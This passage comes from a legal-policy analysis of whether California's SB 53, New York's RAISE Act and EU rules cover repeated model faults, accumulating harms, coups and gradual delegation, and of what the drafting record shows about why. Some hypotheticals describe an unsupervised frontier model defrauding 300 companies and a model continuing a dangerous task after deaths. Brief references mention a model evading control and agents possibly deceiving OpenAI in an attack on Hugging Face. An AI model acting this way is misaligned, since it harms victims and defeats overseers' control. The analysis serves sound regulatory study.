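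If a frontier model had caused the same outage by accident, the conduct list would again exclude it. The outage might also fail to meet the property threshold, despite costing more than five times the required amount. *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (Associated Press, 2024) reports that Delta Air Lines claimed $500 million from CrowdStrike for lost revenue and extra costs after cancelling thousands of flights. SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property", including intangible property, but does not list lost revenue. Delta could argue that it lost the use of its computers, and the instruction to construe the act liberally would support that argument. But the computers still belonged to Delta and worked again after repair, so a court could reasonably reject it.

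Private claims also face limits. CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability to Delta at less than $10 million. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the company relied on contract terms that cap its liability and exclude indirect losses.

A similar fault in an AI model could be worse in one respect. A crashed computer is obvious immediately, while a model could give plausible but wrong answers for weeks before anyone connected the complaints.

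### Rules that look at dependence

The EU AI Act gives some weight to how many organisations rely on a model. The European Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk even if its training used less computation than the usual threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of registered end-users and the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

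The thousand factories would fall well short of that number. A count of users also doesn't measure how much each one depends on the model or whether it has an alternative. CrowdStrike's update affected only a tiny share of Windows computers, but it did great damage because of which computers they were.

If the model were classified as posing systemic risk, the Act's duties for that risk would apply to its developer. As in the food example, the developer could still argue that the risk is not "specific to" high-impact capabilities, because any model might confuse Fahrenheit with Celsius. The AI Office could reply that thousands of companies trust a model with such work only because it is so capable, and that the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions reach. That reply has some force, but the developer's argument is closer to the Act's wording.

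The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, deals with dependence more directly. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. Before it relies on a supplier for an important function, it must consider whether that supplier would be hard to replace. EU supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the financial system. For each supplier, the supervisors assess what effect a large-scale failure would have, which institutions rely on it and how easily they could switch.

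Supervisors can demand information from a critical supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. They can fine it daily if it refuses to cooperate with an investigation, but their recommendations are not binding. As a last resort, national authorities can make a bank stop using the supplier. In November 2025 supervisors named the first 19 critical suppliers, which included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

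DORA's definition of technology services plausibly covers paid access to an AI model, so supervisors could designate a model developer if enough banks came to depend on it. However, DORA mainly addresses outages and security, and it is less clear how it would treat a model that stays online but gives wrong answers. It also protects only the financial sector. US bank regulators can likewise examine some companies that provide services to banks, but neither regime would help the factories.

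### Whether one repair for everyone makes up for one fault

One argument for shared models is that a developer can repair a fault once for everybody. If a thousand factories each ran their own software, many would have faults that nobody ever found. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes a related argument about hiring. When every firm uses one algorithm, an investigator can trace discrimination directly to that algorithm's ranking, whereas with many algorithms the outcome depends on how they combine and on which firm hires first.

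Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, and in the newer one he and Hedden argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. They argue that a shared algorithm would not shut more people out of work, as many fear, because if there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be jobless however many algorithms the firms use. They add that one shared system could combine the judgments of many separate algorithms. In their simulations, such a system chose better candidates than separate algorithms did, although they doubt it would always be practical to build.

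The argument about jobs depends on scarcity. Two firms cannot hire the same person, so a mistake about one candidate creates an opening for another. The factories have no similar limit on the damage, because ruining one oven does not save another. Hedden and Raghavan focus mainly on hiring and leave fields with a different structure, such as medicine, to future research.

CrowdStrike's experience partly supports the case for central repair. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected every computer that had not yet received it. This did not restart the computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July, ten days later, to get about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows back online. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could also restore the previous version quickly for all its customers, but the goods in the ovens would still be ruined. If the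 factories ran their own downloaded copies of the model, the developer could not repair those copies.

A developer can keep most of the benefit of central repair by releasing each update in stages. After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending each new update to a small group first and checking the results before sending it to the next group. It also lets customers choose when and where they receive updates. If the oven update had gone to 1% of the factories first, and someone had noticed the fault before the next stage, the property damage would have been $20 million instead of $2 billion.

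Staged release works less well against a fault that needs a trigger. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's program had been there since February 2024 but caused no failures until an update used the 21st input. A model might similarly work correctly on normal days and fail on the first day of a heatwave or currency crisis. By then every deployer would have had the same version for months, and they would all fail at the same time.

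## Many harms, each below the legal threshold, add up

A faulty update can do $2 billion of damage in one morning. The same amount can also build up over months or years, through events too small to attract much attention individually. Most writing on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, describes one overwhelming event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" type and contrasts it with an "accumulative" type, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

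### From scattered disruptions to collapse

Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals routinely break into household devices. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading has made markets unstable. None of these problems threatens civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents:

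1. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and riots follow.
2. Years of fabricated news have left people distrustful and divided, which slows efforts to restore order.
3. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start making more errors because conditions are so abnormal.
4. Governments busy with crises at home cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

One weakness of this scenario is that its trigger, a simultaneous attack on three continents, is not a modest shock. If a frontier model carried out the attack without human supervision, the attack alone could meet the state definition of catastrophic risk. The state laws might therefore cover the attack, but not most of the erosion that made it fatal. A smaller trigger would fit the theory better, but society would already have to be extremely fragile. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still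 need ways to tell when accumulated disruptions are approaching a dangerous level.

It is also doubtful that a collapse would be permanent, since earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread widely, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a global crisis would be irreversible.

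Jedlička objects that this scenario, like that of Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In Kasirzadeh's account, for example, citizens resist surveillance, but their resistance only leads governments to watch them more closely. The criticism is slightly overstated, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and for feedback that contains a crisis. But Kasirzadeh does not explain why that feedback would eventually fail.

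Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting effects, and replies that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. This is a sensible argument for research, but it doesn't show that the monitoring would work.

A stronger reason to take the theory seriously is that a weakening system may give no warning. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to the build-up to a financial crisis. Banks gradually held less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure prompted stricter rules until the whole system had become fragile. Vredenburgh suggests copying the stress tests that central banks now use, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

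Vredenburgh adds that the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm, may not help. Each new AI system adds very little risk and offers clear benefits, so each decision passes the test even if the whole series would fail it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that a decision-maker should also count how each year's development makes later development harder to stop, and that the total risk must exceed the threshold at some point, even if nobody can tell exactly when. They accept Vredenburgh's point as a description of politics. It also applies to the state laws, because a test applied to one incident at a time can pass every incident in a harmful series.

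Kasirzadeh's scenario is difficult to regulate partly because adding up past losses would not reveal how close a society was to collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies this kind of risk as non-linear. In the next two cases, the total harm is just the sum of the separate harms, but the state definitions are still hard to apply.

### Three hundred frauds of $10 million each

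Suppose a criminal tells a frontier model to make money and leaves it unsupervised for six months. The model impersonates suppliers and persuades 300 companies to pay $10 million each into the criminal's accounts. The total is $3 billion, three times the property threshold. Stolen money is property, and the conduct list includes "theft by false pretense", which is obtaining property by lying. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists fraud among the crimes covered in Illinois, but that makes little difference here. If the developer could foresee this use, the only remaining obstacle to coverage is the requirement that the harm come from a "single incident".

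The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), gives the victims one useful argument. The bill refers to an incident involving a model "engaging in conduct", and conduct can mean a whole course of action. The developer could answer that this reading would leave the word "single" with very little effect. In New York, the developer could add that the legislature chose the single-incident wording deliberately. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act revised the earlier wording to specify harm from a single incident.

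Other areas of law have had to decide when linked events count as one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the World Trade Center's leaseholder argued that the two plane strikes were two insured "occurrences", each worth about $3.5 billion. The attacks counted as one occurrence under a policy form that defined the term to include losses from "one series of similar causes", but a jury found two for a group of insurers whose form did not define it. SB 53 does not define "single incident" either. Reinsurance contracts, which insure insurers, often avoid this dispute for storms by treating all losses within a set period, such as 72 hours, as one event.

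California's theft law asks separately whether several acts count as one and whether their losses can be added together, while SB 53 treats these as one question. The state's Supreme Court held in 2014 that thefts under one scheme can still be separate crimes. But since 2023 the Penal Code has expressly let prosecutors add up the value taken in "distinct but related acts" that share one intention, impulse and plan. That rule helps the developer, because it shows that the Legislature knows how to write an aggregation rule and did not put one in SB 53.

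US securities law goes further. Listed companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents, and the SEC's 2023 rule defines an incident to include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". When it adopted the rule, the SEC gave as examples attacks by the same attacker and attacks by different people who exploit the same weakness. The rule concerns attacks on one company, so it could apply to the 300 frauds only by analogy.

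| Approach | What links the frauds | One criminal with one plan | 300 criminals using one weakness in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance law, counting by cause | A shared cause | Probably one event | Arguable |
| California theft law | One intention, impulse and plan | Separate acts, but one total | Separate acts and separate totals |
| SEC rule, by analogy | The same attacker or the same weakness | One incident | Arguably one incident |

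A court applying SB 53 would probably consider timing and method as well as the plan. If the model sent the same false invoice to all 300 companies over one weekend, it would be natural to call this a "single incident". That label would be strained if the model invented a new story for each victim over six months. The state's reporting form also calls for *the* date of an incident, which fits the weekend example better, while signatories to the EU Code are asked for an incident's start and end dates.

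The developer might still have to plan for the six-month fraud in some form, because the definition concerns risks. A model that can deceive 300 companies in six months could perhaps deceive them in a weekend, and a large developer's framework should cover that possibility if it is foreseeable and material. But if the frauds took six months and a court counted them as 300 separate incidents, the developer would not have to report any of them.

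### Thirty accidents with five deaths each

Suppose that construction companies use a frontier model to operate cranes. The model underestimates how far strong wind pushes a hanging load. Over two years, this causes thirty accidents at different sites, each killing five workers. The total of 150 deaths is three times the casualty threshold.

The thirty accidents share a cause, so an insurer might treat them as one occurrence, but calling them a "single incident" would stretch that phrase even further than in the fraud case. The conduct list is a second obstacle, as it was for the factory ovens, because it does not cover accidental killing. But California treats a killing as murder if the killer knew an act endangered life and consciously disregarded the danger. A lawyer could argue that this describes a model that kept lifting loads in high wind after the first deaths, but would have to show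 that the model knew about the danger.

The definition's ambiguous grammar would matter in this case. If "single incident" and the conduct list limited only the property measure, all 150 deaths would count, but that is the weaker reading for the reasons given earlier.

On the more natural reading, nobody would have to report the accidents to Cal OES, because the operators never lost control of the model. Cal OES's yearly summary would therefore omit the deaths.

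The EU Code treats the two cases differently. Its 10-day duty to report a death would apply to the crane accidents. Under the European Commission's text, a signatory may add similar incidents from the reporting period to its first report, and must also report related patterns it has detected, including aggregate data on near misses. The AI Office could therefore learn about the cranes after the first accident, if the construction company told the developer. It is less clear that the frauds must be reported, because "property" in the Act may mean only physical objects. The signatory's duty before release is clearer for the frauds, because every signatory must assess harmful manipulation, which includes a model's ability to deceive people on a large scale.

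### What the thresholds count

SB 53 counts intangible as well as tangible property, but it does not obviously cover purely economic losses, such as Delta's lost revenue after the CrowdStrike outage. A worker whose job disappears similarly loses future wages but no existing property.

The act does not define "serious injury", so it is also unclear which injuries count toward the casualty threshold. Severe mental illness might qualify, but a developer could argue that the phrase means only physical injury because it appears next to "death". The EU Code, by contrast, expressly includes serious harm to mental health.

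Lost trust and lost rights do not count toward the harm thresholds in the state acts at any scale. If a model helped a government put ten million people under unlawful surveillance, the casualty and property totals could both be zero. Three parts of Kasirzadeh's scenario (manipulation, surveillance and the infringement of rights) consist mainly of losses like these.

The AI Act has no such gap in principle, because its definition of systemic risk has no casualty or money threshold and covers damage to fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains that definition, also defines a "widespread infringement" of EU law, partly by common features such as one operator committing the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at the same time. The Act uses that term in its reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, not in its definition of systemic risk, but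 it shows that legislators can write a rule that treats scattered harms together.

Signatories of the Code must decide whether each systemic risk from a model is acceptable, and also whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. The second requirement suits accumulative harm well, but signatories have wide discretion in applying it. A numerical threshold is easier to enforce, and a company can more easily tell in advance whether it will reach one.

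### Figures on fraud and mental health

Fraud losses are already far above $1 billion a year. In 2024, people filed about 860,000 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and reported $16.6 billion in losses, an average of roughly $19,000 per complaint. The Federal Trade Commission counted $12.5 billion in reported consumer fraud losses that year. The two totals overlap, and many victims never report their losses.

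Neither total shows how much of the fraud involved AI, let alone a frontier model acting without supervision, and victims usually cannot tell. In one well-documented case, the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after an employee joined a video call with AI-generated copies of colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers, which most people would call one fraud. Human criminals appear to have directed it, so even a hundred such cases might not match the conduct list.

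Harm to users' mental health is harder to measure. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. The figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed, and it may have helped some of them.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why small harms that add up are hard to detect. An inspector can examine one dangerous answer, but a gradual change in a user's beliefs leaves no comparable record. If a user becomes lonelier, using the AI system may be a cause of the loneliness, a response to it, or both. Averages can also hide opposite effects. In one study the paper cites, the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some adolescents and negative for others.

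They infer that testing a model's individual answers cannot show that months of use are safe. The argument is sound, but it does not show that months of use are harmful. Li and colleagues also cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

### Whether other laws already handle each harm

The main defence of the single-incident rule is that other laws already deal with small harms. Fraud is a crime, and the families of the construction workers could sue. Regulators also sometimes add up the cases. After several Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit parked emergency vehicles, the US road safety regulator reviewed 956 crashes, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in 2023. The US Treasury's financial crime unit issued a warning in 2024 after banks reported more suspected deepfake fraud.

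A rule that added up every harm would also cover almost any popular product. Suppose people ask a model 10 million medical questions a year, and one answer in 100,000 contributes to a death. That is 100 deaths a year, twice the number in the state definition, even if the model's other answers save thousands of lives. The single-incident rule keeps such a product from counting as a catastrophic risk just because many people use it.

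But under existing law, it can take a long time for anyone to connect scattered deaths. A faulty ignition switch in some General Motors cars could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. People died in separate crashes over about a decade, and the road safety regulator twice decided against opening an investigation. When General Motors recalled the cars in 2014, it initially linked the fault to 13 deaths, but its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124.

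The crane accidents could be harder to investigate than the car accidents. Every employer would have to report the deaths to a workplace safety agency, but the standard federal report does not require employers to name the AI model in use. Thirty agencies or courts might each examine one accident and blame the wind, the operator or the construction company. Families could win compensation in all thirty cases without anyone discovering that the same model had made the same mistake each time, so other sites would keep using it.

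The developer may be the only party able to connect the separate harms, if the model runs on its servers and it keeps adequate logs. It has commercial reasons to look for such a fault, since customers would leave and juries might award large damages. It also has a reason not to look too closely, because evidence that it knew about earlier deaths would strengthen later claims against it. The three state acts do not require it to search for a pattern among harms that each fall outside the definition.

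## What the drafting record shows about why these scenarios were left out

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have counted the 300 frauds together. The bill's text of 8 July 2025 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. Three hundred frauds under one criminal's plan are a scheme. By 5 September, only "single incident" remained. When legislators delete words from a bill, California courts treat that as evidence against reading the law as if the words were still there. The deletion therefore strengthens the developer's argument that the frauds were 300 separate incidents.

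The drafting record also helps show whether legislators chose to leave a scenario out, believed the law required them to, or never considered it. The record is incomplete because legislators negotiate partly in private, so a scenario's absence from a committee's papers doesn't prove that nobody considered it.

### How the wording changed

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047. In March 2024, SB 1047 listed three kinds of severe harm and a catch-all for "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A June draft in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) changed "threats" to "harms" and counted damage from cyberattacks "over multiple related incidents". The California Legislature passed the final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in late August,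 and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill borrowed much of SB 1047's clause on crimes but left out the catch-all. Like SB 1047, it banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments replaced both the harm test and the ban with California's approach.

| | SB 1047, August 2024 | First RAISE text, June 2025 | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53, 5 September 2025 |
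|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | $500 million | $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Linked events | No single-incident rule; a "series of cyberattacks" counts | No single-incident rule | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
| Crimes | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
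| Human role in those crimes | "Limited" oversight | No meaningful intervention | "Limited" intervention | No meaningful oversight |
| Cyberattacks directed by people | Yes, on critical infrastructure | No separate item | Yes | No |
| Evading control | Not a listed harm | Not a listed harm | Listed | Listed |
| Catch-all | Yes | No | No | No |
| Exclusion for lawful federal activity | No | No | No | Yes |
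| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Some changes broadened the law. The committee's amendments of 16 July lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. SB 53 also made a model evading control a separate route to catastrophic risk, whereas SB 1047 had treated a model's unrequested behaviour only as a possible safety incident.

Most of the other changes narrowed the definition, and with it the reporting duty. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as a critical failure of their controls. That wording might have covered the warning signs at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. Under SB 53's July text, a theft of weights would have been reportable even if it injured no one, and deception would have been reportable even if it did not demonstrate increased catastrophic risk. If that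 text had become law, the main dispute over the Hugging Face breach would have been whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

The committee's papers also help clarify the ambiguous grammar of the enacted definition. Both of its 2025 analyses list the casualty and property thresholds as separate bullet points, then set a further condition for "such harm". In the September analysis, the harm had to arise from a single incident of a listed kind. In the July analysis, a scheme or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability would also have been enough. The condition covers both thresholds in each version, which supports reading the single-incident rule and the conduct list as applying to deaths as well as property. This further weakens the argument for adding up the 150 crane deaths.

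### What the older texts would have covered

SB 1047 would have fitted some of the scenarios much better than SB 53 does, most clearly the crane accidents. Involuntary manslaughter can rest on gross negligence, and SB 1047 did not require such crimes to occur in a single incident. A model that kept lifting loads in high wind after the first deaths could plausibly have met its test. The factory ovens could plausibly have met it too, if a sufficiently gross error had killed 60 workers. An oven failure that ruined only goods and machinery would have been harder to include, because careless damage to property is rarely a crime.

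Whether a bloodless coup was covered would have depended on the catch-all. A lawyer could have argued that overthrowing a government is a grave harm to public security, comparable in severity to a large cyberattack. The developer could have replied that courts usually read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before them, which here were weapons, attacks and crimes. It is uncertain which argument would have won, but the developer would at least have had to consider the question. SB 53 gives developers no comparable reason to do so.

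The catch-all would probably not have covered gradual delegation or the spoiled food. Nobody's safety is obviously at risk when a benefits agency can no longer work without AI, and wasted food is an economic loss. California's retreat from SB 1047 therefore explains only some of the omissions.

### The European drafts

The first draft of the EU Code, published on 14 November 2024, listed six systemic risks. Four of them, with some rewording, became the specified systemic risks in today's Code. The other two were large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. By the third draft, of 11 March 2025, only the four were mandatory, and discrimination had moved to a list of risks for signatories to consider. The final text of 10 July 2025 kept this division. Concentration of power is on the final text's optional list, and none of the drafts made it mandatory.

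Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected to the change. They wrote to the Commission in March 2025 that the draft made it voluntary for companies to address risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the drafting process because it thought the Code did too little to protect reliable information. Google and Meta, by contrast, criticised the drafts as too demanding, and Meta refused to sign the final Code, arguing that it went far beyond the Act.

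The drafters therefore chose, in public and over objections, to treat these risks as optional. But the critics mostly argued about discrimination, disinformation and fundamental rights, so their objections provide little evidence of how carefully anyone considered a coup by a company's leader or a failure among interacting agents.

### Evidence that legislators chose the omissions

The best evidence that these scenarios were left out deliberately is in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September. It lists changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Some excluded lawful federal activity and losses in equity value, and made certain incidents reportable only if they cause actual harm. Others removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

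This shows where the federal exclusion came from, but not which opponent asked for it or what reason they gave. It also doesn't specifically explain why "scheme, or course of conduct" was dropped, though that change might fall under the committee's general entry on "narrowing and refining various definitions".

Industry groups wanted the bill to be broader in one respect and clearer in another. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wrote that it should also cover small developers, because companies like DeepSeek can build risky models. They also wanted clearer limits on when employees could report a danger, and called the bill's terms "inherently subjective". An open-ended catch-all would have been hard to reconcile with that preference for clear limits. But the parts of their letter that the committee printed do not mention coups, gradual delegation or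 harms that add up, so they are weak evidence that lobbying removed those scenarios.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, adopted three categories of risk from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio:

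- malicious use, such as scams, cyberattacks and biological attacks;
- malfunctions, including unreliable output, bias and loss of control;
- systemic risks, which come from wide deployment and include job losses, market concentration and single points of failure.

SB 53's findings mention only "malicious uses and malfunctions". The third category, which is the closest to several of the scenarios, is missing.

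In his statement for the July hearing, Wiener made a similar selection when he quoted Bommasani and colleagues. They had described growing but unclear evidence for large-scale effects on the labour market, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". Wiener started the quotation at "AI-enabled hacking", which left out the labour market. The bill's findings give the same shortened list. Someone evidently decided that the bill would not address jobs, consistent with the California report, which explicitly does not cover the future of work, data centres' effects on the environment or every form of misuse.

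The report also recommended starting with a tightly defined set of reportable harms, because too many reports can hide the important ones, followed by regular reviews to look for new kinds of risk. It suggested that lawmakers might let agencies widen the criteria themselves. SB 53 started narrowly but gave no agency the power to widen its definition of catastrophic risk, and its yearly review of definitions does not cover that term.

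Two other documents show less than they seem to about why these scenarios were left out. In SB 53's findings, legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed". This shows that they deliberately limited which developers the law covers, not which disasters. In his veto message, Newsom likewise objected to SB 1047's focus on the largest models, and he did not criticise its catch-all. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or being used in a high-risk setting. A bill that followed this complaint closely might have come nearer to covering the benefits agency scenario than SB 53 does.

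### Evidence that the law forced the omissions

California's record offers little support for the idea that constitutional limits explain the federal exclusion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis does not discuss such limits, and it presents the exclusion as an answer to opponents, not as a legal necessity. Newsom's veto message rejected the view that California has no role in regulating the national-security implications of AI. The Legislature's lawyers may still have given private advice about federal operations, and a cautious lawyer might have suggested the exclusion.

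Bommasani and colleagues raise the legal concern that requiring a company to publish information may violate its First Amendment right to free speech. They say a disclosure rule is more likely to survive if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not excessive. They added this point after receiving comments on a draft. The concern could explain a preference for concrete dangers such as nerve agents, since a company's published view on whether its chief executive might seize power would be neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. But they discuss transparency in general and do not apply the point to any of these scenarios.

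Legal limits explain more in Europe. The AI Act excludes national security because of the EU's founding treaties, although those treaties did not clearly require every exemption for private suppliers. The Code's drafters also had to work within the Act's definition, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Much weaker models can also discriminate, which might explain why discrimination became an optional risk. The definition is a less convincing reason to make concentration of power optional, because the coup scenarios depend on the most advanced capabilities.

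### Assumptions that nobody seems to have tested

California's legislators had heard of these dangers. Both of the committee's 2025 analyses warn of the repeated-fault scenario, in which critical sectors rely on a few frontier models and a flaw in one of them could cause systemic failures. They also quote Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, on the risk that "those in control of powerful systems" might use them to suppress dissent, which describes much of what a company leader or a government might do.

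The analyses then explain the bill's definition without addressing whether it covers either danger. They use the California report's test of whether a model adds to the risks that society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July that each item on the list was something that previously "would have required expert-level knowledge". This fits making a pathogen or writing malware well but not theft or assault, which need no expertise. The test also gives no obvious reason to leave out coups, since replacing thousands of soldiers and officials with obedient AI would be a new capability too.

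The focus on capabilities seems to have come with an assumption about who causes harm. In the California report, the malicious actors are scammers, hackers and makers of weapons, and malfunctions happen to people who use a model as intended. Neither description fits well for a chief executive with a perfectly obedient model, or for an agency whose model mostly works. SB 53 is built on the same assumption, because it relies on the developer's managers to assess and report the danger. The analyses don't discuss the possibility that those managers are the danger, apart from the bill's rule that a report accusing an officer of wrongdoing must not go to that officer.

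Gradual delegation received even less attention as a danger, and the record mainly presents automation like the benefits agency's as progress. The 2024 analysis of SB 1047 does quote an open letter on whether society should "automate away all the jobs" and risk losing control of civilisation. But the July 2025 analysis opens by listing the automation of "bureaucratic functions" among AI's possible benefits, and a model that becomes autonomous and disrupts infrastructure among its possible harms.

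The drafting record contains very little about interacting systems. The 2024 analysis quotes federal guidance that mentions risks from a system's "interactions with other AI systems". SB 1047 also referred to harm from a model combined with "other models", but only in an exclusion for cases where the covered model had not materially contributed to the harm. Its drafters had thought about several models working inside one product, but these documents show no sign that they had considered separate companies' agents reacting to one another in a market.

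### The most likely explanation for each scenario

These judgments concern the state laws unless otherwise marked in the table. A "strong" rating means a document directly links the omission to the explanation. "Moderate" means the documents make the explanation more likely than the alternatives, and "weak" means the explanation is inferred mostly from what the documents leave out.

| Scenario | Best-supported explanation | Strength | Main evidence |
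|---|---|---|---|
| A company leader takes power | Untested assumption about who misuses AI | Moderate | The committee quoted the danger but never compared it with the definition |
| A government misuses AI (state laws) | Deliberate choice | Strong | The federal exclusion was a concession to opponents |
| A government misuses AI (EU) | Legal limits | Strong for state bodies, moderate for private suppliers | The EU treaties reserve national security to member states |
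| Gradual delegation | Untested assumption that automation is a benefit | Moderate | The findings omit systemic risks; the effects on jobs were left out deliberately |
| Interacting systems | Untested assumption | Weak | Only passing references to other systems |
| One fault repeated everywhere | Deliberate choice | Moderate | The committee described the danger, and SB 53 dropped SB 1047's crimes of negligence |
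| Many small harms | Deliberate choice | Strong, though the reason is unknown | An earlier draft covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" |

The omission of coups, in the first row, could reasonably be read as deliberate. A legislator who read Hendrycks's warning and voted for the bill may have decided that coups belonged in another law. But the committee gave reasons for other limits on the bill and none for leaving out coups.

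### The same people and texts

The agreement between the three state laws is weaker evidence of deliberate choice than it seems, because the states did not start from separate drafts. New York first borrowed from SB 1047 and then copied SB 53, a move Hochul presented as giving the leading technology states a common standard. Illinois used nearly the same definition. If California's drafters overlooked something, New York and Illinois probably copied the mistake.

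Two advocacy groups, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, sponsored both of Wiener's bills. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is connected with Hendrycks's organisation, sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53.

Several experts also contributed to both the California report and the EU Code. Bengio led the international report that supplied the three categories of risk, reviewed a draft of the California report and chaired one of the groups that wrote the Code's Safety and Security Chapter. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, helped write the California report and was a vice-chair of another of the Code's groups. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a vice-chair of the same group, reviewed the California draft. The September analysis names the EU AI Act as one of SB 53's inspirations.

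This overlap is unsurprising in a small field, and it may have made the laws more consistent. But experts who shared much of the same background research produced a European list that mentions concentration of power and interactions between AI systems, while California's Legislature passed a definition that mentions neither. The ideas were available to both, so lack of expert knowledge is a poor explanation for California's narrower text.

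## What constitutional, liability and EU law allow against diffuse harms

Constitutional limits explain few of the gaps in the state laws, but they would affect any attempt to fill them. Diffuse harm builds up across so many people, causes or years that no single event accounts for much of it. The benefits agency's gradual delegation, price collusion between AI agents and the 300 frauds are examples. A legislature could respond by letting victims sue, prohibiting conduct or making companies disclose information, and each approach faces different legal obstacles.

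### Injury and causation

Anyone who sues in a US federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and serious criminals. Congress had given all of them a right to sue over the bureau's carelessness. The Supreme Court limited that claim to the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses, reasoning that a false entry causes no concrete harm if it stays in the bureau's files.

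Congress therefore could not let every citizen sue in federal court on the ground that AI had weakened the public's influence over government. A claimant whose benefits the agency wrongly stopped would have standing, but the court would review only that decision and not the agency's ten years of delegation to AI.

A plaintiff can have standing to sue even if the defendant is responsible for only a small share of a large problem. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles, although US transport produced only about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide. But Massachusetts was losing coastline, a concrete injury, and the Court gave weight to its status as a state.

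Standing rules limit who can sue but don't limit what a legislature can require. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and does not have to show that a violation hurt anyone. State courts have their own standing rules, which can be more generous than federal rules.

Causation is a similar obstacle for lawsuits. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant's fault was a substantial factor in the harm. The family of a worker killed by a crane could try to show this, but a citizen who blamed one developer for the benefits agency's dependence on AI would struggle, because the agency could have bought another company's model. A regulatory duty can apply without proof of causation, just as a speed limit applies to drivers who hit nobody. SB 53's definition does require a developer's activity to "materially contribute" to the harm, but the Legislature could have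 left that requirement out.

### Vagueness

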